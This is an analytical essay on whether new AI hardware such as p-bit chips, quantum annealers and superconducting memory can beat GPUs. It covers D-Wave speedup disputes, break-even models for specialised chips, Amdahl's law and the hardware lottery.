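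The tape-out does not show whether CN101 outperforms a GPU. Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* argues that new hardware should run the models people already use, and criticises p-bits because users have to train new models for them. Z1T supports that criticism, since Extropic had to replace standard attention and remove most of the connections to make a language model fit.

### The case for new algorithms

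Supporters of p-bits see the lack of suitable models as an opportunity. Extropic's *Thermodynamic computing from zero to one* argues that researchers designed today's algorithms for GPUs because GPUs were already popular. Guillaume Verdon, Extropic's founder, said in *Thermodynamic computing becomes cool*, in Communications of the ACM, that AI is naturally suited to random devices because it is about shaping probability distributions. A language model, for example, chooses each token at random from a distribution, but nearly all the energy is used to calculate the distribution, not to choose from it.

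A diffusion model can divide its work between a neural network and random sampling in many ways, and Singh and colleagues argue that developers now put nearly all of it into the network because that suits GPUs. They tried a version with much more sampling, in which noise spreads through the connections of a known physical system instead of affecting each element separately. On two models of magnetic materials, its results were closer to the correct distributions than those of standard diffusion.

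Each result took 49,500 rounds of Gibbs sampling, so the method could benefit greatly from a faster sampler. But the researchers knew the connections in those materials in advance. Nobody knows the equivalent connections for language or photographs, so a network would have to learn them.

Researchers have studied Boltzmann machines, which are networks of this kind, since the 1980s, but most eventually moved to other neural networks, partly because sampling was slow on ordinary computers. That history therefore doesn't show how Boltzmann machines would perform on hardware built for them. Simulations can't fully settle the question either, because they are too slow for large networks. The largest network that Jelinčič and colleagues simulated for their main comparison had only about 50,000 p-bits, less than a fifth of the number on one Z1 chip.

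Kerem Çamsarı's laboratory produced both the million-p-bit machine and the diffusion study. In UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, he says the real question is whether probabilistic hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed at suitable tasks. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he co-founded Flucta, a start-up developing probabilistic chips for AI.

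A convincing test would set a target for the quality of the result, such as a language model's loss on a given text, and let each side choose the model and number format that reach it most efficiently. The GPU would process as many requests together as the required response time allowed. Researchers would measure the time, electricity and hardware cost of each complete system, including its memory, FPGAs, readout and links between chips.

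They would also need to repeat the test with larger models. In their simulations, Jelinčič and colleagues found that adding more p-bits without adding connections could make the images worse, and that larger networks needed more rounds of sampling. If the same happened with language, the energy saving would shrink as models grew.

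## When have better algorithms on ordinary chips erased a hardware lead?

Researchers have run public tests of this kind on quantum annealers, which look for low-energy patterns as p-bit chips do. The Canadian company D-Wave has sold these machines since 2011, and outside groups have repeatedly tried to match its results on ordinary computers. One lead of more than 100 million-fold disappeared within months, when other researchers compared the machine with better algorithms.

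### The Ising problem

Annealers work on Ising problems, named after a model of magnetism. Each variable, or spin, is either up (+1) or down (−1), and the aim is to find the pattern with the lowest energy:

energy = −Σ hᵢsᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ is the value of spin i. The field hᵢ favours up if it is positive and down if it is negative. The coupling Jᵢⱼ favours patterns where spins i and j agree if it is positive and disagree if it is negative. Programmers can rewrite many routing, scheduling and design problems in this form. Checking every pattern works only for small problems, since 945 spins have more than 10²⁸⁴ patterns. No known algorithm solves the hardest cases quickly.

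Suppose four spins form a ring in which A is next to B and C, and D is next to B and C. Each neighbouring pair has a coupling of 1. A and B have fields of 0.5, and C and D have fields of −1. Three of the 16 patterns show why the search can be difficult:

| A | B | C | D | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Down | Down | −3 |
| Down | Up | Down | Down | −2 |
| Down | Down | Down | Down | −5 |

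The best pattern has all four spins down. In the top row, every spin follows its own field, and flipping any single spin raises the energy, so a program that accepted only improvements would stay stuck at −3.

Simulated annealing, an algorithm for ordinary computers, escapes by sometimes accepting a worse pattern. It accepts a rise in energy of ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a simulated temperature that the program gradually lowers. Flipping A raises the energy by 1, so the program accepts that flip 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2, but 0.7 per cent at 0.2. Once A is down, flipping B lowers the energy to −5.

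D-Wave's spins, or qubits, are tiny superconducting loops in which current can flow in either direction. A run begins with a strong magnetic effect that puts every qubit into an equal mixture of up and down. The machine then weakens this effect while strengthening the problem's fields and couplings. Through quantum tunnelling, A and B can reverse together without the energy needed to pass through the middle row. Tunnelling becomes exponentially less likely as more spins have to reverse together, so it helps most with barriers that are high but narrow.

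Both methods can end in the wrong pattern, so users repeat them. If one run succeeds with probability s, the number of runs needed to find the answer with probability p is log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − s). With a 10 per cent success rate, 99 per cent confidence takes 44 runs.

### What counts as a speedup

In *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014) distinguished several meanings of "quantum speedup". A "strong" speedup is a lead over the best possible classical algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary computer. That algorithm is usually unknown, so researchers compare with the best one available. A "limited" speedup is a lead over a classical algorithm that takes the same approach, such as simulated annealing. It would suggest that quantum effects help, but not that the quantum machine is the best way to solve the problem.

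Rønnow and colleagues tested a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits on problems with random couplings. Counting only annealing time, it was up to 10 times as fast as simulated annealing on some problems, but at least 100 times slower on many others. They found no evidence of even a limited speedup across the whole set. When they included the time to program the machine and read out results, most of its advantage on individual problems disappeared. D-Wave had done better in an earlier test, which they attribute to that test comparing it with general-purpose software running on a single processor core.

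They also explained how an overly long minimum run time can look like a quantum advantage. The machine's shortest possible run was 20 microseconds, longer than ideal for every problem they tried. This wasted time on small problems, so the machine's total time grew misleadingly slowly as problems got larger.

Random problems may have been a poor test of tunnelling, because their energy barriers tend to be low.

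### Google's 100-million-fold result

In *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* (2015), Denchev, Boixo and colleagues at Google designed a problem with high, narrow barriers. It resembles the four-spin example, but has groups of eight spins instead of two. Flipping one of these groups a spin at a time means climbing a barrier of about 15.5 units instead of 1. The largest version had 945 spins in many such groups.

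On that version, the D-Wave 2X was 180 million times as fast as simulated annealing on one processor core. A typical problem took simulated annealing about a billion runs, or roughly 109 days, while the D-Wave needed about 0.05 seconds. The runs were independent, so 1,000 cores could have shared them and cut the lead to about 180,000-fold.

A better algorithm removed the rest of the lead. In the four-spin example, a program that flips A and B together goes straight from −3 to −5 without meeting the barrier. Denchev and colleagues acknowledged existing programs could do something similar for their problem, and said they could not claim a quantum speedup. They described such programs as comparable to D-Wave in one passage and much faster in another.

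Four months later, *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems* (Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) gave a wider comparison. D-Wave's solution time grew more slowly with problem size than simulated annealing's, but faster than that of several other classical algorithms, including general ones that did not exploit the structure of Google's problem. One of these general algorithms compares two copies of the system and flips whole connected regions where they differ. Programs designed for this problem took about as long as D-Wave at the sizes tested.

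Mandrà and colleagues considered it slightly unfair to use a program designed for the test. But Google had designed the test to suit the annealer, and a customer with one important problem would use whatever solved it fastest. The general algorithms also scaled better than the annealer, and they are stronger evidence about annealers as a whole.

Denchev and colleagues expected that annealers with more connections between qubits would defeat these programs. Mandrà and colleagues agreed that the general method might do poorly on densely connected problems. But they found that wide barriers, which tunnelling can't easily cross, became more common as Google's problem grew. They estimated that the machine's advantage over simulated annealing might start to fade at about 2,000 qubits.

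### Simulating magnets

D-Wave's strongest later claim was about physics rather than optimisation. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) used an annealer to simulate magnets as conditions changed over a few nanoseconds, then measured how strongly each pair of spins tended to agree. An exact description of N quantum spins generally needs 2ᴺ numbers, which is more than 10¹⁹ for 64 spins. The annealer doesn't have to calculate these numbers because it is itself a network of quantum spins.

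*Science* published the work in March 2025, and D-Wave's press release *Beyond Classical* said the machine had done in minutes what would take a GPU supercomputer nearly a million years. The team had tried hard to find a good classical baseline. In UBC Blusson QMI's *research achieves major milestone in quantum annealing*, D-Wave's chief scientist cites about 100,000 GPU and CPU hours of simulation. But *Quantum Advantage* (2026) explains that the researchers estimated the classical computing resources needed for larger magnets by extrapolating from one method, matrix product states, which stores a compressed description of the spins as a chain and so suits two- and three-dimensional magnets poorly.

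Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, arranged the compressed description in the same shape as the magnet. They kept it small with belief propagation, which passes summaries between neighbouring parts until the summaries stop changing, and made more careful corrections when they measured the result. For a fixed annealing time, the amount of computation grew only in proportion to the number of spins. Of the four types of network that D-Wave had used, their results were more accurate than the annealer's on the cylinder and the diamond lattice, and about as accurate on a cubic lattice of paired spins.

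*Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) also reported accuracy similar to the annealer's, using a different classical method. King told Castelvecchi that Tindall's group had done only "a subset of what we did" (*Controversial ‘Quantum Advantage’ Claim Made by Computing Firm D-Wave*, 2025). D-Wave's team argued similarly in *Comment on: "Dynamics of disordered quantum systems"* (2025). It accepted that the new methods had narrowed its claim but denied that they overturned it.

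By May 2026, D-Wave's defence rested mainly on the fourth type of network, the biclique. A biclique has two groups of spins, and every spin in one connects to every spin in the other. Tindall's method needs exponentially more computation as the number of connections per spin rises, so it can't handle large bicliques directly.

Sels (2026), in *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*, then simulated them with little computation by treating each spin as a rotating classical arrow. The program starts the arrows in random directions that reflect the quantum uncertainty, then averages many runs. On networks of up to 16 spins, a measure of overall magnetic order correlated more than 99 per cent with exact results, except at the longest annealing times. Agreement improved as the networks grew. In larger networks, Sels also reproduced the expected changes in this order with size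 and annealing time. But he did not check the correlation of every pair of spins, so he did not show that the method could replace all of the annealer's output.

Wiersema, a co-author of D-Wave's paper, compared pair correlations in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026). The simulation roughly matched the annealer's error on all four types of network at sizes where accurate reference results exist, though the larger paired-spin lattices were difficult. On a 72-qubit biclique, which is too large for such reference results, the simulation differed from the annealer by about 7.6 per cent.

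The simulations took hundreds of GPU hours, while the annealer took seconds. At 700 watts per GPU, 300 GPU hours would use 210 kilowatt-hours. Even if the annealer and its refrigerator drew 25 kilowatts, they could run for more than eight hours on that. The main part of the computation in Wiersema's method also grows with the sixth power of the number of spins, so doubling the spins would multiply it by 64. The largest problems in D-Wave's experiment still require too much computation for this method.

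### Simulated bifurcation

Researchers can also adapt ideas from unconventional machines into algorithms for digital chips. Hayato Goto, a researcher at Toshiba, proposed a quantum computer made of oscillators that each settle into one of two states. In 2019 he and his colleagues published simulated bifurcation, an algorithm based on the classical version of that machine.

Each spin becomes the position x of a simulated ball. Without couplings, the ball moves in a landscape whose height is

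x⁴ ÷ 4 + (1 − p) × x² ÷ 2

When p is below 1, there is one valley, at x = 0. The program gradually increases p, and once p passes 1 the valley splits, or bifurcates, into two, at plus and minus √(p − 1). The couplings push each ball towards one side or the other, depending on where its neighbours are. At the end, a positive x counts as up and a negative x as down. The final pattern usually has low energy, though not always the lowest possible.

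Simulated bifurcation suits digital hardware because all the balls can move at once. In simulated annealing, coupled spins normally have to be updated one at a time, since flipping one changes whether the other should flip. Most of the work in simulated bifurcation is multiplying the matrix of couplings by the list of positions, which GPUs do well. *High-Parallel FPGA-Based Discrete Simulated Bifurcation for Large-Scale Optimization* (2025) describes several versions on FPGAs, but notes that most studies test only Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. Max-Cut needs couplings but no fields, so it represents only some of the problems customers might want to solve.

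Other digital methods have beaten physical Ising machines. *Probabilistic Computing Optimization of Complex Spin-Glass Topologies* (2025) cites a 2020 FPGA solver that was 10 million times as fast as a quantum annealer on densely connected Max-Cut problems, and 150 times as fast as an optical machine. The problem favoured the FPGA over the annealer, however, because a D-Wave qubit connects to only a few others, so the annealer has to use several qubits for each densely connected variable.

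New devices may in turn run simulated bifurcation better than GPUs. *BEOL Ferroelectric Compute-in-Memory Ising Machine for Simulated Bifurcation* (2025) reports speedups of 34.5 to 160.6 times over an Nvidia A6000 GPU on 40 standard Max-Cut problems, with slightly better solutions. But the new design also had a better method for choosing starting positions, which the GPU did not use. A GPU using the same method would be a fairer baseline, and the A6000 dates from 2020.

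### Tang's recommendation algorithm

A theoretical lead can disappear in the same way. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. It assumed that a few underlying tastes explain most customers' choices, and it was exponentially faster than any known classical method. Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, set out to show that no classical algorithm could match it, but in 2018 she found one that nearly did.

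The quantum algorithm relied on data stored in a form that was easy to load into a quantum computer. Tang showed that the same form lets an ordinary computer quickly sample entries at random, favouring the most informative ones. A small sample is enough to produce a good recommendation without reading the whole table of customers and products. The classical algorithm was still slower in theory, but no longer exponentially slower. Much of the apparent quantum advantage had come from comparing the quantum algorithm with classical algorithms that didn't have the same access to the data.

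### Choosing a fair baseline

As with p-bit chips, a fair test compares systems at equal solution quality and counts all the time and energy each one uses, here including setup, cooling and readout. The baseline should be the best known algorithm on the best current chip. Google's comparison held quality equal by requiring both sides to find the best pattern with 99 per cent probability, but the baseline for its headline figure was a weak algorithm on a single core.

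Even a fair comparison can be overturned if someone finds a better algorithm. In 2019 Google said that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a sampling task that its Sycamore quantum chip had finished in minutes. *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021) reports that a better algorithm on a newer supercomputer could do the same task within a week.

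Better algorithms have not erased every hardware lead. Bitcoin-mining chips are still far ahead of GPUs because nobody has found a shortcut through SHA-256 large enough to close the gap. D-Wave's annealer is still much faster than Wiersema's method at simulating magnets to similar accuracy, and no published method has reproduced all its pair correlations on the largest bicliques. For optimisation, Sels argues that classical results like his leave little prospect of a practical quantum advantage.

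## How large an advantage does a new architecture need?

A new machine will have to compete with the chips and algorithms that exist when it goes on sale, so it can fail even if it beats today's best GPU running today's best algorithm. The advantage it needs depends on how long it takes to develop, how quickly GPUs improve in the meantime, whether it can run new algorithms, and how much of the whole computer it improves.

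### One fixed chip against a series of better ones

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth model a buyer who can either choose one specialised chip, whose speed never changes, or spend the same money over T years on a series of general-purpose chips, each faster than the last. The better choice is whichever does more work in total.

Let the first general chip have a speed of 1 and the specialised chip a speed of S. General chips get faster at a continuous rate r, the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement. Over T years, the total work is:

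- specialised chip: S × T
- general chips: the area under the curve e^(rt) from 0 to T, which is (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r

Setting the two equal gives the break-even speed-up:

S = (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over the period. At 48 per cent a year, r is 0.392 and the average over five years is 3.1. A specialised chip that costs as much as five years of general chips therefore has to be 3.1 times as fast as the first of them.

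T depends on prices, and the price of a specialised chip depends on how many its maker can sell. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that either kind costs about $50 to manufacture. A general chip carries another $50 of fixed costs and lasts four years, while all the specialised chips together have to cover a fixed cost of $30 million. If the maker produces N of them, then

T = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000 ÷ N) ÷ 100

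If a maker produces 83,000 chips, fixed costs come to $361 per chip and the total cost to $411, the same as 16.5 years of general chips. At 48 per cent a year, the formula gives a break-even speed-up of 98, close to the 100 that Thompson and Spanuth report for this volume. The table shows how many chips a maker has to produce to break even. The volumes at 29 per cent, the rate for 2004 to 2008, are calculated with the same formula, and the others are from Thompson and Spanuth.

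| Speed-up | General chips improve 48% a year | 29% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 51,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 98,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 409,000 | 81,000 |

An application that could use about 83,000 chips needed a 100-fold speed-up in the early 2000s, but only a twofold one by 2008 to 2013.

Some of these results depend on an unrealistic assumption about how long people keep chips. If the maker produces 15,000 specialised chips, each costs $2,050, as much as 82 years of general chips, and nobody would run a chip for that long. For about the same money, a buyer whose work splits up easily could buy 20 general chips now and replace them after four years. Over those four years, the specialised chip would need to be only about 20 times as fast, not 100. For small speed-ups, the assumption instead favours the specialised chip. If the maker produces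 81,000, each costs 4.2 times as much as a general chip, so a twofold speed-up would not justify the price for someone who replaces it after four years. The maker would have to produce 200,000 to bring the price down to twice that of a general chip.

The break-even volume rises in proportion to the fixed cost, which can include rewriting software. Thompson and Spanuth assume this costs $11 per line of code. A program of 100,000 lines would add about $1 million to the fixed cost, while the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would add about $500 million and raise the break-even volume almost 18-fold.

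The price-performance of AI chips now rises about as fast as that of ordinary processors did at their peak, so the 48 per cent column applies to a GPU's rivals. AI chips also cost far more to make. With a design cost of $500 million and the B200's production cost of about $6,400, the formula gives a break-even volume of about 22,000 chips for a 10-fold speed-up and 136,000 for a twofold one. This assumes both makers add the same percentage for profit.

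### Four years from design to sale

The model leaves out the time it takes to develop the specialised chip. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49 times a year, GPUs become 1.49⁴, or about 4.9, times as cost-effective in four years. A machine that takes four years to develop would therefore have to be 4.9 times as cost-effective as today's GPUs just to equal the new GPUs available when it ships. To match new GPUs after two years in service, it would need an advantage of about 11 over today's GPUs, or 7.5 to match the average of new GPUs over those two years.

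These figures are illustrative and sensitive to both the delay and the rate. In the table, 36 and 66 per cent are the bounds of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, and 8 per cent is the rate for ordinary processors from 2008 to 2013.

| GPU improvement per year | Two years | Four years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 36% | 1.8× | 3.4× | 6.3× |
| 49% | 2.2× | 4.9× | 11× |
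| 66% | 2.8× | 7.6× | 21× |

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, says a new chip usually takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. These figures apply to digital chips made with familiar methods. A new kind of device can take much longer, because its developers first have to learn to manufacture it reliably.

Lucky timing also matters, because GPUs improve in jumps. A rival that shipped in mid-2024 would have competed with GPUs only slightly more cost-effective than those of early 2023, but by the end of 2025 it would have competed with GPUs two and a half to three times as cost-effective as the early 2023 ones.

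Makino's rule is that a special-purpose computer needs a 100-fold advantage over ordinary computers to cover five years of development and five of use. This assumes that ordinary computers improve by 58 per cent a year. If they improve by 49 per cent a year, the advantage needed over the same ten years is 54-fold. Commercial AI chips need a smaller advantage because their makers expect to replace them sooner.

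### When new algorithms don't run on the new machine

If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, they reduce the computation needed 81-fold in four years. A new machine that could run none of the new algorithms would need an advantage of about 400-fold (81 × 4.9) to make up for both better algorithms and better GPUs.

That is an extreme case, because most machines could use at least some of the new methods. The next table shows the required advantage after four years for different rates of algorithmic progress, assuming GPUs improve 1.49-fold a year. The share of algorithmic progress that carries over to the new machine is measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of an 81-fold gain is a 9-fold gain.

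| Algorithmic progress per year | All carries over | 90% carries over | Half carries over | None carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 8.3× | 14× |
| 3× | 4.9× | 7.6× | 44× | 400× |
| 10× | 4.9× | 12× | 490× | 49,000× |

Better training data should carry over to any machine that can train or run a similar model. Patel and Han found a 1.24-fold gain a year from training recipes alone. At that rate, a machine that could use the new data but not the new recipes would need about a 12-fold advantage after four years.

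Adopting new algorithms late does far less harm than being unable to run them. If engineers always take six months to adapt the latest methods to the new machine, it stays behind by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and needs an advantage of 8.5.

Progress on existing hardware can also be much faster than 3-fold a year. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) tracked the text prompt with median energy use on its Gemini assistant. In the year to May 2025, emissions from the electricity used for that prompt fell 47-fold. By Google's own accounting, its electricity also became about 1.4 times cleaner, so energy use must have fallen about 33-fold. That fall includes changes in models, hardware and how busy the machines were, so it isn't a clean measure of algorithmic progress. But a company that set out in May 2024 to build a machine using a thirtieth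 of Google's energy per prompt would have lost its whole advantage within a year, unless the machine could benefit from most of the same changes.

### A large gain on part of the work

A new device usually replaces only part of a computer. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a device handles a fraction f of the original energy use and improves that part by a factor of s, then

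overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If a device uses 10,000 times less energy than a GPU on work that accounts for 60 per cent of total energy use, the total falls only 2.5-fold, because the other 40 per cent is unchanged. If the device could take over work that accounts for 99 per cent, the total would fall 99-fold. Once a device is much more efficient than a GPU, a designer gains far more by giving it a larger share of the work than by improving it further.

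Google's measurements come close to the 60 per cent case. A typical Gemini prompt took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025:

- AI chips in use: 58 per cent
- ordinary processors and memory in the host computers: 25 per cent
- idle machines kept ready for extra demand: 10 per cent
- cooling, power conversion and other overheads: 8 per cent

AI chips that used no energy while working would cut the total of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt about 2.4-fold. If the energy for idle machines and cooling fell in proportion, the gain would be about 3.3-fold. A device that replaced only the arithmetic would save less, because the figure for AI chips also covers communication between them. When Google counted only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres, it got 0.10 watt-hours per prompt. Comparing a new chip's own energy use with the full 0.24 would therefore exaggerate its advantage.

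Because of Amdahl's law, a development delay can erase a system's lead even if its specialised device stays far ahead. If GPUs become 4.9 times as efficient in four years, the device that was 10,000 times as efficient will still be about 2,000 times as efficient on its part of the work. The whole system will keep its 2.5-fold lead if its makers combine the device with ordinary processors and memory that have improved as much as GPUs. But if they use four-year-old parts for the rest, the whole system will use about twice as much energy as a new GPU system.

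### A memory bit that needs a refrigerator

Superconducting memory shows how supporting equipment can offset much of a device's gain. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a vortex, a whirlpool of current around a thread of magnetic field, in a thin film of niobium. The vortex could rest in either of two positions a few nanometres apart, which could represent 0 and 1. The researchers pushed it back and forth with an alternating current and used a magnetic sensor on the tip of a needle to measure how far its motion lagged behind the push. They used this lag to calculate the energy lost in each cycle.

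The measurements were of a vortex being pushed back and forth, so the researchers used a simulation fitted to them to estimate the energy needed to erase a bit. A full cycle moves the vortex twice. Erasure moves it once in half the cases and not at all in the other half, when the bit already has the right value, so on average it takes about a quarter of the energy of a full cycle. The estimate was about 5 times the Landauer limit, the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit, at the operating temperature of 4.2 kelvin.

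The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so it is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin than at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of electricity to remove one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin (300 − 4.2, divided by 4.2). Adding the joule used by the device itself brings the total to 71 joules, which exactly cancels the benefit of the lower temperature.

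Real refrigerators need more power than an ideal one. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) gives just under 400 watts per watt of heat removed for the best systems and about 1,000 for the small ones that most laboratories use. *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) reports that refrigerators reach 2 to 20 per cent of ideal efficiency, which works out at roughly 350 to 3,500 watts per watt removed. The table applies some of these figures to the memory bit.

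| Refrigerator | Joules per erased bit | Multiple of the room-temperature limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.07 |
| Ideal | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 |
| 400 watts per watt | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 28 |
| 1,000 watts per watt | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 70 |

Ordinary chips use about a million times as much energy per operation as the limit, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские физики приблизились к теоретическому пределу энергоэффективности компьютерной памяти* (2026). On that basis, the vortex is about 14 million times as efficient as ordinary chips if the refrigerator's energy is excluded, and 14,000 to 36,000 times as efficient if it is included. Amir (2026) also points out in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that cooling considerably shrinks the claimed advantage.

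Most of what remains comes from comparing a bare memory cell with an operation on a complete chip. On Dally's figures, reading from a separate memory chip takes 20 picojoules per bit, about 250 million times as much as the vortex uses with a good refrigerator. If a computer still had to move data that way, a better memory cell would barely reduce its energy use.

The cell would also lose its contents in a fraction of a millisecond, because the trap behind the estimate is so shallow that heat alone moves the vortex about 7,000 times a second. The trap that held its vortex most securely also used the most energy. Fridman and colleagues expect that a memory could work at up to 250 million operations a second, with energy use about 10 times the limit rather than 5. They suggest using the memory beside quantum computers, which already need a refrigerator.

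Complete superconducting processors could keep more of their advantage. In simulations, the neural-network design in *SupeRBNN* (2023) is about 10,000 times as efficient as conventional transistors cooled to 77 kelvin, or 100 to 1,000 times as efficient when refrigeration is included for both. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024) cites clock rates 20 times as high as those of ordinary chips, on-chip power 100 times lower and communication 10,000 times as efficient. But it warns that such figures do not show how a complete AI system would perform. By Amdahl's law, the overall improvement could depend more on the smallest of these gains than on the largest.

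### The hardware lottery

Comparisons on existing AI models also favour GPUs, because researchers have spent years choosing and refining algorithms that run well on them. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the CPUs of the time were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. The field widely accepted deep networks only after researchers began training them on GPUs. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

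Other ideas may lack suitable hardware today. Capsule networks, introduced in 2017, were meant to help image-recognition systems handle rotated objects and represent how parts fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips tuned for transformers could similarly hold back text diffusion, which produces a whole passage by refining it in stages instead of writing one token at a time.

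Such cases don't prove that GPUs have kept better algorithms from succeeding. Hooker acknowledges that researchers can rarely tell how a neglected idea would have done on other hardware, and capsule networks might have lost anyway.

Because of the hardware lottery, a test on transformers may understate what a new architecture could do with algorithms designed for it, as supporters of probabilistic chips argue. But the lottery also makes the architecture harder to sell, because buyers want to run today's models and most researchers will keep improving methods for the hardware they have. Chip makers also tend to design for established algorithms because, as Hooker reports, a chip pays for itself only if people will use it for the same purpose for more than three years.

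### How easily software can move

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for new kinds of machine before those machines are widely available. This would shorten the delay after a launch and give manufacturers a reason to build the hardware.

GPUs show that programmers can adapt software to an unfamiliar chip. Chipmakers designed GPUs for computer graphics, and for years only the most determined programmers used them for anything else. Tools such as Nvidia's CUDA made this much easier. But GPUs were already in almost every personal computer, and people who wanted better graphics had paid for their development. Neural-network researchers had to rewrite their programs but did not have to finance a new chip or wait for one. A new architecture lacks that advantage unless it also has another market.

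A specialised processor that is hard to program may fail even if it has a large market. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which went into the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. They discontinued the Cell line three years later, partly because it was hard to program, according to Thompson and Spanuth.

AI tools could make rewriting software much cheaper. At $11 a line, moving a program the size of Microsoft Office costs about $500 million, but it would cost $5 million if AI cut that by 99 per cent. OpenAI's AI-assisted porting to Jalapeño took no more than two months. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year, staying two months behind permanently would reduce algorithmic efficiency by a factor of only 1.2.

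This evidence comes from a digital chip with a conventional matrix unit, so the AI tools only had to write new code for the same calculations. Adapting a language model to probabilistic hardware is harder because, as with Extropic's Z1T, the model itself has to change. Developers would have to train the new model and test whether it still worked well. AI may speed up that research too, but evidence that it can translate code quickly doesn't show this.

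Cheap porting also makes customers easier to lose. Thompson and Spanuth note that the cost of rewriting code slows switching both to and from a specialised chip, so it protects the chip once people have adopted it. If AI removes that cost, a rival could win customers from Nvidia with a small advantage and lose them again when the next GPU arrives.

AI may also shorten chip development, but its effect on the required advantage depends on how much it speeds up GPU improvement. Halving a four-year development time would cut the required factor from 4.9 to 2.2. If AI also made GPUs improve as much in one year as they now do in two, the factor would return to 4.9.

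### What lowers the bar

Slower progress in GPUs would help every rival architecture. If GPUs improved by 8 per cent a year, they would improve by a factor of only 1.4 during the four years spent developing a rival. Thompson and Spanuth compare computers with electric motors, which improved slowly. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, while Hamilton-Beach sold a general-purpose home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. That motor never became powerful and cheap enough to run them all, so manufacturers made different motors for fans, mixers and blenders.

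Thompson and Spanuth also argue that a slowdown can reinforce itself. When customers move to specialised chips, makers of general-purpose ones have less money to develop the next generation, so progress slows further and more customers leave. GPUs have so far benefited from the opposite process, because AI has greatly increased spending on them. GPUs are also still some way from the physical limits of CMOS, so rivals can't count on a slowdown soon.

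A shortage of electricity makes energy efficiency more valuable. On Ho and colleagues' figures, five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. If power is plentiful, a chip with the same price and speed that uses half the energy saves its owner less than 5 per cent of the combined cost of chip and electricity. But if a data centre can't get more power, the same chip lets it do twice as much work, provided the rest of the system becomes equally efficient. The owner might then accept a chip that costs more per operation.

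A very large buyer that designs its own chip needs a much smaller technical lead, because it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Excluding design and running costs, its chip needs only 32 to 43 per cent of a B200's performance to compete. If GPUs improved 4.9-fold during the chip's development and Nvidia kept the same margin, the chip would need to be 1.6 to 2.1 times as good as today's GPU.

Using standard factories keeps fixed costs down. In 2018, Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of producing a specialised chip at about $80 million with the newest manufacturing process, or $30 million with an older one. Building a factory for a new generation of chips cost about $7 billion, and developing the process cost roughly the same again. If a new material needed an investment of $14 billion, its fixed cost would be about 470 times that of a specialised chip made with the older process. For a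 10-fold speed-up over general chips that improve 8 per cent a year, the break-even volume would rise from 27,000 chips to nearly 13 million. A small pilot factory would cost far less, but it would also produce fewer chips. Standard factories also let a rival use the same improved transistors as Nvidia. Superconducting circuits lack this benefit, since shrinking them does not reduce the energy they need to switch.

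### Checking a claimed gain

Suppose a company plans to sell a product in four years and says its prototype does arithmetic with a thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. The following questions help estimate how much of that gain a customer would see.

1. Has anyone measured it? A simulation, a test circuit and a finished chip are very different kinds of evidence. Assume here that the company has measured the thousandfold gain on a working chip.
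2. Is the baseline the best known algorithm on a current GPU? If the company chose a two-year-old GPU and efficiency improves 40 per cent a year, the gain falls to about 510.
3. How good will GPUs be at launch? Four more years at 40 per cent a year reduce it to about 130.
4. How much of the system does it cover? The total should include memory, converters, communication, cooling and any ordinary processors. If arithmetic takes 60 per cent of the energy and the rest of the system is as efficient as a rival's, the overall gain is 2.5.
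5. Which algorithms can it run? If the product stays six months behind and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the gain falls to 1.4.
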